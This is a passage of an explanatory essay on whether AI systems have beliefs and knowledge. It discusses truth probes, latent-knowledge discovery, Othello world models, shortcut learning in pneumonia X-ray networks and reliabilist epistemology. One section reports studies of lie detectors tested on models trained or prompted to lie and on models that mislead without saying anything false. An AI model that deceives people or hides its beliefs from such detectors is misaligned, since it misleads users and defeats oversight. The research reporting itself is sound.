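Nayebi concludes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish situations that its tasks never test. Tests can rule out shortcuts that would have been good enough for the original task by adding longer goals (as with the door), unusual conditions (as with the detours), or new questions about familiar data (as with the forces on planets).

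The hospital's five years of correct answers cover many cases, but possibly a narrow range of them. Doctors asked about ordinary patients under ordinary conditions, and mostly wanted a single answer. A better test would have the model manage simulated patients for weeks while doctors kept changing the goals. The testers could make the usual drug unavailable, or have a nurse give a different one by mistake. They could also write up the same patient's history in two ways and check that the model recommended the same treatment for both.

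### A recoverable model may not be one the system uses

Even when the theorem applies, the agent may not use the model that an outsider recovers, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Their result shows that the agent encodes a world model in its policy, but not that it plans with that model, and they don't claim to show what the agent knows.

Imagine that the supply robot has a printed card listing the correct first move for each value of *k*. The robot follows the card, turning right for values up to 2 and left from 3 onwards. An outsider who watched it could work out that the door opens on about 30% of pushes. But the robot only looks up a row on the card, and nothing in the robot uses that probability to predict anything.

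A defender of the theorem could reply that a robot able to handle every possible goal would need an impossibly large card, since, according to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Such a robot would almost have to calculate its moves from something more compact. This argument is reasonable, but it goes beyond the theorem, whose proof uses only a small set of simple goals that a card could cover.

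The difference would show up if someone oiled the door and told the robot that it now opened on 90% of pushes. A robot that calculated its moves from the old probability could replace that one number and update all its choices. The robot with the card would keep turning left at 3 until someone gave it a new card.

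## Which internal states count as a system's beliefs

The robot with the card chooses as if it believes that the door opens on 30% of pushes, but nothing inside it uses that probability. Whether it has this belief depends on what a belief is. This matters here because, on most accounts of knowledge, knowing a proposition requires believing it.

### Two accounts of belief

On the representational account, a belief is an internal state that stands for some part of the world, forms and changes in response to evidence, and combines with the system's goals to guide what it does. For example, a doctor may believe that a patient is allergic to penicillin because she read it in the chart. The belief leads her to prescribe a different drug, and she would abandon the belief if she learned that the chart was someone else's.

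On the interpretive account, a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves from its circuits, but does much better by assuming that it wants to win and believes its queen is under attack. Dennett thought that if such predictions work reliably, there is no further question about whether the computer really has beliefs. The robot with the card stops behaving like a believer once the door is oiled.

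The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker could believe almost anything, her words could mean almost anything. The interpreter therefore has to assume that she is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that belief doesn't always require an internal representation, but recommend looking for one in language models. Economists can use payments to reveal people's beliefs. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *x* of rain and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't. If she is 70% sure of rain, she can expect 79 cents from reporting 70%, but only 70 cents from reporting 100%. A language model can't collect the money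 and might not care about it. But researchers can read and edit all of its activations, and can restart it with no memory of the previous test.

Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that language models offered too little behaviour to interpret, because they only produced text. Agents that use tools and pursue goals over many steps offer more. Nayebi's lotteries, for example, can reveal how likely an agent takes an outcome to be, as long as the agent is trying to win.

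### Training and testing a truth probe

A probe is a simple model trained to read a given piece of information out of a network's activations, such as the classifier that Basu and colleagues trained to spot dangerous cases. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true using only the activations that the statement produces.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a truth probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed. They applied it to LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta with 60 layers. The procedure has four steps:

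1. Collect short statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat".
2. Run each statement through the language model and record the activations for its last word at one late layer. Information in these models flows only forward, so the activations for earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.
3. Train a small network to turn these activations into a number close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself doesn't change.
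4. Test the probe on a subject left out of its training, for example on animals after training it on cities, companies, chemical elements and so on.

The rebuilt probes classified about 80% of statements correctly on average. Testing on a new subject should show that a probe has learned something more general than facts about cities. But Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one layer, accuracy on scientific facts fell from 82% to 37%, which is worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so the probes may have been partly ignoring it.

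They then trained new probes on the original scientific facts as well as negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts at the same layer rose only to 57%. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive statements but not elsewhere.

Adding more negations to the training data would probably help, but people could still label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of those are also widely believed and easy to check online. A hospital therefore couldn't easily tell a probe for medical truth from a probe for what medical textbooks contain. The two would differ where the textbooks were wrong, which is where the hospital would most want to know what its model believed.

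### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The rebuilt probe does unevenly:

| Requirement | What it demands | The rebuilt probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What the probe reads out is mostly true, on questions the model should get right | About 80% on simple statements |
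| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | Fails on negations |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | Fair: about 73% for animals, 88% for cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its output | Unknown without editing the activations |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs that help explain why a model succeeds. Truth is also much easier to test than reasonableness. The requirement may seem too strict, since people can have false beliefs, and a model trained entirely on lies might draw reasonable conclusions from them and be wrong about everything. But it works like Davidson's principle of charity. Researchers begin with obvious questions, and once they can reliably read true beliefs, they can use the same method to look for false ones.

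Coherence requires the probe to give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same score whichever half comes first, and that score must be consistent with the scores for the two halves. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe shouldn't score both "even" and "odd" as true.

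Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A network that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about drugs in another would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use what they learned from cities to read its beliefs about drugs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of such variation even within one subject. In their experiments, the pattern that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements.

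A belief differs from merely available information in that the system uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices, so she makes excellent forecasts by reversing his predictions. Her forecasts come entirely from his advice, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract correct answers from a network that doesn't treat them as correct.

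Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief by editing that state. Suppose a probe has found what seems to be a model's belief that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin. If researchers push the activations towards "false", the model should stop withdrawing clarithromycin from patients who take both drugs. The results are harder to interpret when nobody knows what else the model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them to produce different answers.

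A state can affect some outputs and not others. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) replaced Claude's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". This changed the language Claude named but not the language it wrote in. If the pattern was a belief about the language, Claude used it for reporting but not for writing.

### Consistency without truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge* tried to find beliefs without any labels, by relying on coherence alone. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a probe to make this sum as small as possible across all the pairs:

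[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

Here *p* is the probe's output for each version. The first term is 0 when the two outputs add up to 1. The second is 0 only when one output is 0, which stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Because nobody has to supply the right answers, the method seemed to offer a way to learn what a model believes about questions people can't answer.

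Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass this test perfectly. Suppose a probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is odd. It passes because its two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, but it detects only whether the number of letters is even or odd. A real probe tends to learn whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

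Farquhar and colleagues tested probes that were supposed to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead.

They also tried a more realistic distraction, telling the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews and then giving her opinion of each one. The probes mostly recovered Alice's opinion, regardless of the review. The researchers acknowledged that the probes might have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt. In another experiment, Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't state her answer for the text in question, but nearly half of the probes still predicted it. Those probes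 differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by grouping similar activations and removing the differences between groups before training the probe. This could well get rid of "Banana" and "Shed". Alice is a harder problem, because her beliefs would have the same logical structure as the model's. Keeping track of what many different people believe would help a model predict internet text, so a search for coherent beliefs could find any of those people's beliefs.

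### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Probes can work well when researchers can establish the right answer independently. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model had taken an answer from its prompt or from memory. The best scored 0.96 out of 1. A similar probe might help a hospital tell whether a model had read about a patient's allergy in the record or assumed it.

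Establishing what a model believes is harder. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compares four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and on 31 others that were only prompted to lie. Cooney checked for the hidden beliefs in the trained models' written reasoning. Among the prompted models, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

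Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, averaging 82% across lies and truthful statements. Cooney notes that it did well partly because he had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Asking a model whether its own statements are truthful works surprisingly well for detecting lies. Anthropic researchers tried this with several models, including ones they had trained to lie. Given one truthful statement and one lie, the models ranked the truthful one higher 82% of the time on average. The best technique, which used a model trained to be more honest, raised this to 88%. But the lying models had not learned to defend their lies when asked to judge them, so a more consistent liar might be harder to detect.

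Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A model that told a patient "the scan showed no fracture" but left out the tumour would mislead the patient without making a false statement for the probe to detect.

A probe that can output only "true" or "false" assigns the model a belief on every question, even when the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) introduces a probe with more than two possible outputs. This seems a clear improvement, since having no belief about a patient's blood type is different from believing that it isn't O.

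### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Language models are difficult partly because nobody can list everything they might represent. Board games don't have this problem. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the whole position, but working out the colour of one disc can require following many moves made after it was placed.

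Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict a legal next move. It was not given the board, the rules, or the fact that C4 is next to C5.

The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It couldn't have done this by memorizing games, because a network trained without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

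They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only weight and add the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one extra layer of computation got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe's extra computation alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

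The network might still not have been using the board that the probe read from its activations, so Li and colleagues edited that board. They chose a square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe read the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the network otherwise tended to restore the original colour. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so they could check whether the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

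They did this for 1,000 positions and counted both the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal ones that it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edits. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network could not have seen these unreachable positions in training, so it must have been working out legal moves from the board it represented.

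This is much better evidence of belief than a probe alone can give. The network represents E6 accurately and uses that representation much as a player uses a belief about where the discs are. The interpretive account gives the same result, since anyone predicting the network's moves after the edit should treat it as believing that E6 is black. The network seems to lack breadth, however, because it represents only one small world and has no evident goal beyond predicting moves in it.

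Later work has disputed how the network represents the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes can read the board from the same network if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. So the network seems to represent "E6 is mine" more directly than "E6 is black". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the investigation to several other language models.

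It is also uncertain how much of the board such networks track. Vafa, Chang and colleagues, who tested the orbit model, also briefly trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect boards tended to allow the same next moves as the correct ones. A network trained only to predict legal moves may track little more than it needs for that task.

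### Libraries and librarians

One objection to attributing beliefs to language models is that they contain information only in the way a library does. A library can contain the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda without believing it. Shanahan made a similar comparison with Wikipedia in 2022. He argued that a language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others, and so can't distinguish truth from falsehood in the way that belief requires.

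Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but true beliefs about predators and food helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. The Othello network supports this reply, since it was trained only to predict moves and ended up tracking the board. This shows that training a system to predict doesn't rule out its having beliefs, but it doesn't show that any particular language model has them.

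Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald proposed a more specific test in 2024. They argued that the library view can account for the new sentences models write, because those sentences can inherit their meaning from the human writing they draw on. New names are harder for the view to explain. Suppose a hospital's model finds six patients with the same unusual rash, calls them "the Marlow group", and then uses the name consistently. The name refers to those six patients, but no human writer used it for them, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training data.

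A natural explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to those patients and believes things about them. Lederman and Mahowald point out that someone who holds the interpretive account can accept this without supposing the model is conscious or even very intelligent. A defender of the library view could answer that the name gets its reference from the doctors who read the report. That seems less plausible if the model uses the name correctly for weeks in notes that nobody reads.

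### Role-play and contradictions

Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that it is often better to see a chatbot as playing a character than as expressing beliefs of its own. In their example, a model playing 20 questions claims to have thought of an object. A person playing honestly would have one object in mind throughout, but if the user reruns the model's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

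This is good evidence that the model had no belief about which object it had chosen. It may still have had other beliefs, because the objects it named had to fit its earlier answers. Similarly, an actor playing a doctor can say false things about his patients while relying on real beliefs about medicine. In practice, it is hard to tell a character's beliefs from the model's own, as Farquhar and colleagues found with Alice. If a hospital asks a model to play an anxious patient for a training exercise, a probe might detect the patient's belief that he has cancer instead of what the model itself represents as true.

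Models also give contradictory answers when the wording changes, like the one that answers both "Berlin" and "Hamburg". In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models whether true statements were true. The models were right 86% of the time when asked directly, and 92% when the question began with "I know that" followed by the statement. A small increase could be reasonable, since a user's claim to know something is some evidence that it is true.

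Other changes are harder to justify. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 school mathematics problems along with evidence that contradicted the correct reasoning. Its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-4o's average confidence on science questions from about 93% to 86%, though it should have made no difference. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave more consistently.

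People contradict themselves too, and a patient's survey answers can depend on the order of the questions. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require only enough coherence for talk of beliefs to be useful. A model could be coherent enough about common drug interactions for us to say it has beliefs about them, but so inconsistent about rare ones that it would be misleading to say it believes anything definite about them.

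### Judging claims without beliefs

Perhaps a hospital can judge a system's outputs without the concept of belief. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that language models have beliefs but argues that their outputs still function as knowledge claims, because users treat them as informative. People can then ask whether the system had enough evidence for what it asserted. A chatbot that promises a Tuesday delivery without access to tracking data has made an unjustified claim, whatever its internal states are.

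This approach also detects a fault that a study of beliefs alone could miss. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. DeVilling argues that if the model states every answer without any sign of doubt, it still misleads its users, who will be wrong 30% of the time if they trust it.

A hospital could hold its model to this standard without settling whether the model believes anything. But to judge whether a claim was justified, it would have to find out which part of the record had produced the claim. The answers alone wouldn't show this, because the model that identified sepsis from the ward name made the same claims as the one that used the blood results, and both models received the blood results.

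## What separates knowledge from reliably correct output

Most people would say the model that read the ward name didn't know who had sepsis, even though all its answers were correct. Philosophers have spent decades trying to explain what such answers lack.

Under the traditional definition of knowledge, a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Edmund Gettier described people who meet all three conditions and still don't know that P.

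In one of Gettier's examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket and Jones won't get the job.

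The example assumes that a justified belief can be false, and that a person is justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from a justified belief. Someone could reject the first assumption and say that only certainties are justified, but then almost none of what hospital staff believe about their patients would be justified.

A machine can be right in the same way. Suppose a chest hospital and a general clinic use the same network to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. Pneumonia is present in 95% of the hospital's patients and 5% of the clinic's. Technicians at the hospital place a small metal token in the corner of every X-ray, and the network has learned to classify X-rays by the token alone. It is right about 95% of the patients at each place. One day a technician leaves a token on the clinic's machine by mistake. The network diagnoses the next patient with pneumonia because of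 the token, and the patient happens to have it.

The network's ordinary successes differ slightly from Smith's case, because Smith reasoned from a falsehood, that Jones would get the job. When the token is where it belongs, the network relies on nothing false, since the X-ray does come from the chest hospital and most patients there do have pneumonia. The network is more like a doctor who has seen only the address on the envelope. She could reasonably say that the patient probably has pneumonia, but not that she knows it. Similarly, people with lottery tickets usually don't count as knowing that they will lose, even when their chance of winning is far below one in 20.

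### A network that could recognize the hospital

The token network is an example of shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a real case, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

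Researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They scored it by how often it ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| New X-rays used for the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training data | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either alone, which makes sense if it was using the difference between the hospitals. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined test.

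The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. It had learned to detect the metal tokens that technicians put in the corner of the picture. But most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem.

This shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a clue. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence that it did from an experiment in which they assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the trained network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from them and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana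 scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there were positive, but all four of the unbalanced sets produced the same pattern.

Some shortcuts would work at every hospital. Patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube by the time of the X-ray, so a network could learn to look for the tube. It might then miss untreated patients in the emergency department. More recent models take shortcuts too. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) found that leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly even without the images.

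### Reliable processes

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how it was formed. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) gives the simplest version of this view: a belief is justified if and only if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This explains why sight and memory usually justify beliefs while guessing and wishful thinking don't.

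The theory is attractive to people who work on AI because it doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) adopt a view of this kind, saying that a system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. They acknowledge that some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way people do.

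The token network is right 95% of the time. Goldman thought the word "justified" was too vague for an exact threshold, but 95% would satisfy most people. If justified true belief of this kind were enough for knowledge, the network would know, for 95 in every 100 patients at the chest hospital, that the patient had pneumonia. It would lose this knowledge if the hospital began to admit healthy people for check-ups, even though the network itself had not changed. Reliabilists accept this consequence because sight would also be unreliable in a world full of mirages.

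Reliabilists don't have to accept that the token network knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. Goldman required both in a later theory of knowledge. The network is globally reliable at these two hospitals, but it isn't locally reliable, because if a particular patient at the chest hospital had been healthy, it would still have classified her as having pneumonia.

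A fact that a language model recalls from training is a better candidate for knowledge. Suppose the hospital's model outputs the claim that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin. Researchers discovered this interaction, textbooks reported it, and training on those textbooks shaped the model's parameters. If the textbooks are mostly accurate and the model usually recalls them correctly, the process is reliable. It also depends on the interaction itself, because the textbooks would not have reported it if the drugs didn't interact.

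### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick built this last idea into his definition of knowledge in 1981. On his view, someone who knows that *p* must meet two conditions besides having a true belief:

1. If *p* were false, and she used the same method to form a belief about it, she would not believe *p*.
2. If *p* were true in slightly different circumstances, and she used the same method, she would still believe *p*.

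Beddor calls the first condition sensitivity and compares it to a perfect thermometer, which reads 98 when it is 98 degrees outside and wouldn't read 98 otherwise. The token network fails this condition. If the patient had been healthy but had gone to the same hospital for her X-ray, the token would still have been in the corner and the network would have given the same answer, whereas a network that examined her lungs would have given a different one.

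Whether a model's recalled answer would have been different if the fact had been different depends on when the fact changed. Suppose the model correctly says that a drug is still on sale. If regulators had banned the drug ten years ago, the ban would have appeared in the training data, and the model would have answered differently. If they had banned it this morning, a model with no access to the news would still say that it was on sale. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) similarly distinguishes corrections people made before training, which a model trained only on text can inherit, from later changes, which cannot affect its output. A system that can search the regulator's website can find out about a later ban, but it may not be able to find out about changes to other facts.

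If the drug were not on sale, the reason would probably be a recent ban, so the model seems to fail Nozick's test. The test may be too strict. Ernest Sosa described dropping a bag of rubbish down a chute and believing that it would soon be in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had caught on the way down, yet most people would say that he knows where it is going.

Many philosophers therefore prefer a condition called safety, which is unrelated to AI safety. A belief is safe if it is true in the nearest possible worlds where the person forms it by the same method. The bag could hardly have caught, so Sosa's belief is safe. If regulators rarely ban drugs and have no concerns about this one, the model's belief that the drug is on sale is also safe, though neither belief is sensitive.

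Safety is worse at ruling out the token network. If a patient has been seriously ill with pneumonia for a week, she could not easily have been healthy today. So she has pneumonia in all the nearest worlds where the network diagnoses it. The network's belief about her therefore meets the definition of safety, even though the network hasn't examined her lungs.

A defender of safety can reply that nearby cases should include other patients. The network could easily have received the next X-ray in the pile, and one in 20 of those would have produced a false belief. Mathematics requires a similar change. Because 83 is necessarily a factor of 8,051, a program that answered "yes" to every question about factors would have a perfectly safe belief about this one. Counting its answers about other numbers gives the right result, that the belief is not safe, but someone then has to decide which patients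 and numbers are similar enough to count.

### Success that comes from ability

In his own theory, Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits *because* of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Smith's belief about the coins was likewise not apt, because he reasoned well but was right by luck.

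Sosa calls an apt belief "animal knowledge." "Reflective knowledge" also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt, so it takes some grasp of one's own abilities. A radiologist who can read X-rays in good light, and knows that she can't in bad light, has both kinds.

On this account, the token network is skilled at detecting tokens, not pneumonia. It is right about pneumonia because of how doctors sort patients between the two hospitals. This explanation seems to identify the network's flaw better than an error count does.

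It is hard to say exactly why the radiologist's skill is different. Her method also depends on helpful surroundings, since it would fail if pneumonia didn't cast a shadow on an X-ray. A causal connection to the disease doesn't set her belief apart either, because the token has one too. The patient's pneumonia sent her to the chest hospital, which put the token on her X-ray. In 1967 Goldman suggested that knowledge requires an appropriate causal connection between a fact and a belief, and the token shows how heavily this account depends on what counts as "appropriate".

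*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Sosa's terms to language models that take the correct action but explain it incorrectly. It concludes that their outputs can be accurate without being apt. That is possible, but a wrong explanation doesn't prove it. When researchers made Claude call a Spanish passage French, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, presumably because of its ability to write Spanish. A wrong explanation is stronger evidence that a model lacks reflective knowledge than that it lacks animal knowledge.

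Linda Zagzebski's version of virtue theory also requires the right motive. A person knows something if she reaches the truth through acts of intellectual virtue, which include caring about the truth. DeVilling argues that developers instead train chatbots to satisfy the people who rate their answers, and that these raters prefer confident answers and mark down "I don't know". This is a reason to doubt that chatbots have Zagzebski's virtues. It doesn't show that training to satisfy raters produced a model's answer about simvastatin, because the model may have learned that answer from pharmacology textbooks before anyone rated its answers.

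Timothy Williamson thinks that knowledge is more basic than belief and justification, so no one can define it by adding conditions to true belief. He instead explains belief in terms of knowledge, roughly as treating something as if one knew it. On this view, one can know only truths, and he can deny that the token network knows who has pneumonia without naming a condition it fails to meet. The view fits the history of failed definitions well, but it doesn't give a hospital a way to test a model.

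Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. If he is right, a blood result in a patient's file is part of a system's evidence only if the system knows the result. A hospital therefore can't first list the system's evidence and then check whether the system has used all of it.

### A clairvoyant and a human thermometer

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability isn't enough even for justification. He imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, and none that he has it. One day he comes to believe, correctly but for no reason he is aware of, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought Norman's belief was irrational from Norman's own point of view, and so not justified.

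Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp example raises the same doubt. A surgeon has secretly put a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees and has never wondered why he has such thoughts. He is right, but Lehrer denied that he knows the temperature.

A diagnostic network could easily resemble Norman. It might be right about nearly every patient without it or anyone else knowing how. If BonJour is right, five years of correct answers would give the hospital good reason to believe the network, but wouldn't make the network's beliefs justified.

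Goldman replied that justification can also depend on processes that a believer should have used but didn't. In his view, Norman should have reflected that he had no way of knowing where the President was, and he would then have given up the belief. This reply works for an ordinary person, who has plenty of reasons to doubt clairvoyance, but it is less convincing for Norman, because BonJour stipulates that he has none.

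Jack Lyons proposed instead that a belief not based on other beliefs must come from a system that developed through learning and inborn dispositions, which excludes the surgeon's device. A trained network might qualify, since its abilities came from learning. But engineers can copy its parameters onto a new machine in minutes, much as the surgeon installed the device. It would be odd if the original knew a patient's diagnosis and the copy didn't.

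Reliabilists can also accept that Norman and Truetemp know. The intuition that they don't is less stable than it seems. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found in 2008 that people were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature just after reading about a lucky guess, and less willing just after reading about a clear case of knowledge. Sosa's distinction offers a compromise, on which Truetemp has animal but not reflective knowledge of the temperature.

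### Which process has to be reliable

Reliabilism has another problem, which affects machines at least as much as people. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman describe a woman who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Only a type of process can be reliable or unreliable, because the particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once. But her process belongs to endless types, some very reliable and some not, including seeing, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window).

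Now suppose the hospital's model correctly answers a question about clarithromycin and simvastatin. The hospital has checked the model's last 10,000 answers and requires 95% reliability for justification. Here are some invented results:

| Type of process | Answers | Correct | Reliability | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering any question | 10,000 | 9,100 | 91% | No |
| Answering about medicines | 2,000 | 1,920 | 96% | Yes |
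| Answering about drug interactions | 400 | 332 | 83% | No |
| Answering about interactions with statins such as simvastatin | 50 | 49 | 98% | Yes |
| The same, from an unsorted list of medicines | 10 | 9 | 90% | No |
| Answering this exact prompt | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

The answer and everything that happened inside the network are the same in every row of the table, but the verdict changes five times from top to bottom.

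Conee and Feldman require a solution to choose the type by a general principle rather than case by case, to give plausible verdicts, and not to bring in another theory under the name of reliabilism. A solution that recognized only the two types "based on good evidence" and "based on bad evidence" would fail the third requirement. They call the prospects for meeting all three "worse than bleak".

The whole network is too broad a type of process, because it would make every answer equally justified, from the capital of Germany to the dose of a drug that appeared once in the training data. Everyday categories for how people form beliefs are also too broad. For example, a hasty glance is enough to show that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has.

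A single prompt is too narrow for measuring reliability. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its reliability on that prompt is either 100% or zero. Every correct answer would then be justified, including the lucky guesses that justification was supposed to exclude. Reliability on a topic can fall between these extremes, but as the table shows, topic boundaries can be drawn in many ways.

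Researchers could perhaps look inside the network and group answers by the mechanism that produced them, which would at least separate diagnoses based on tokens from diagnoses based on lungs. This would reduce the number of possible groupings but still leave more than one. Conee and Feldman object to the equivalent proposal for people because science classifies one process in several ways at once, for example as electrochemical, perceptual and visual. A network's answer might likewise be classified as the output of a few components of one layer or as the output of a mechanism that retrieves all sorts of facts.

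The pneumonia network shows that the problem arises in practice. It scored 0.931, 0.805 or 0.733 depending on which X-rays the researchers counted. Mount Sinai could sensibly ignore the first figure and use the second, because its doctors have to tell which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia. But it would then be choosing the type according to its own purposes.

### Five definitions as tests

Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions of knowledge to language models. They tried three of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the statement "Platypuses are mammals".

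| Definition | What a model must do | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True belief, in a strict sense of belief | Be confident of the statement and everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | Fails |
| Justified true belief | Be confident of the statement, with sound reasoning or training data to support it | Passes |
| Knowledge as basic, after Williamson | Have the statement in its "knowledge bank" | Not tried |
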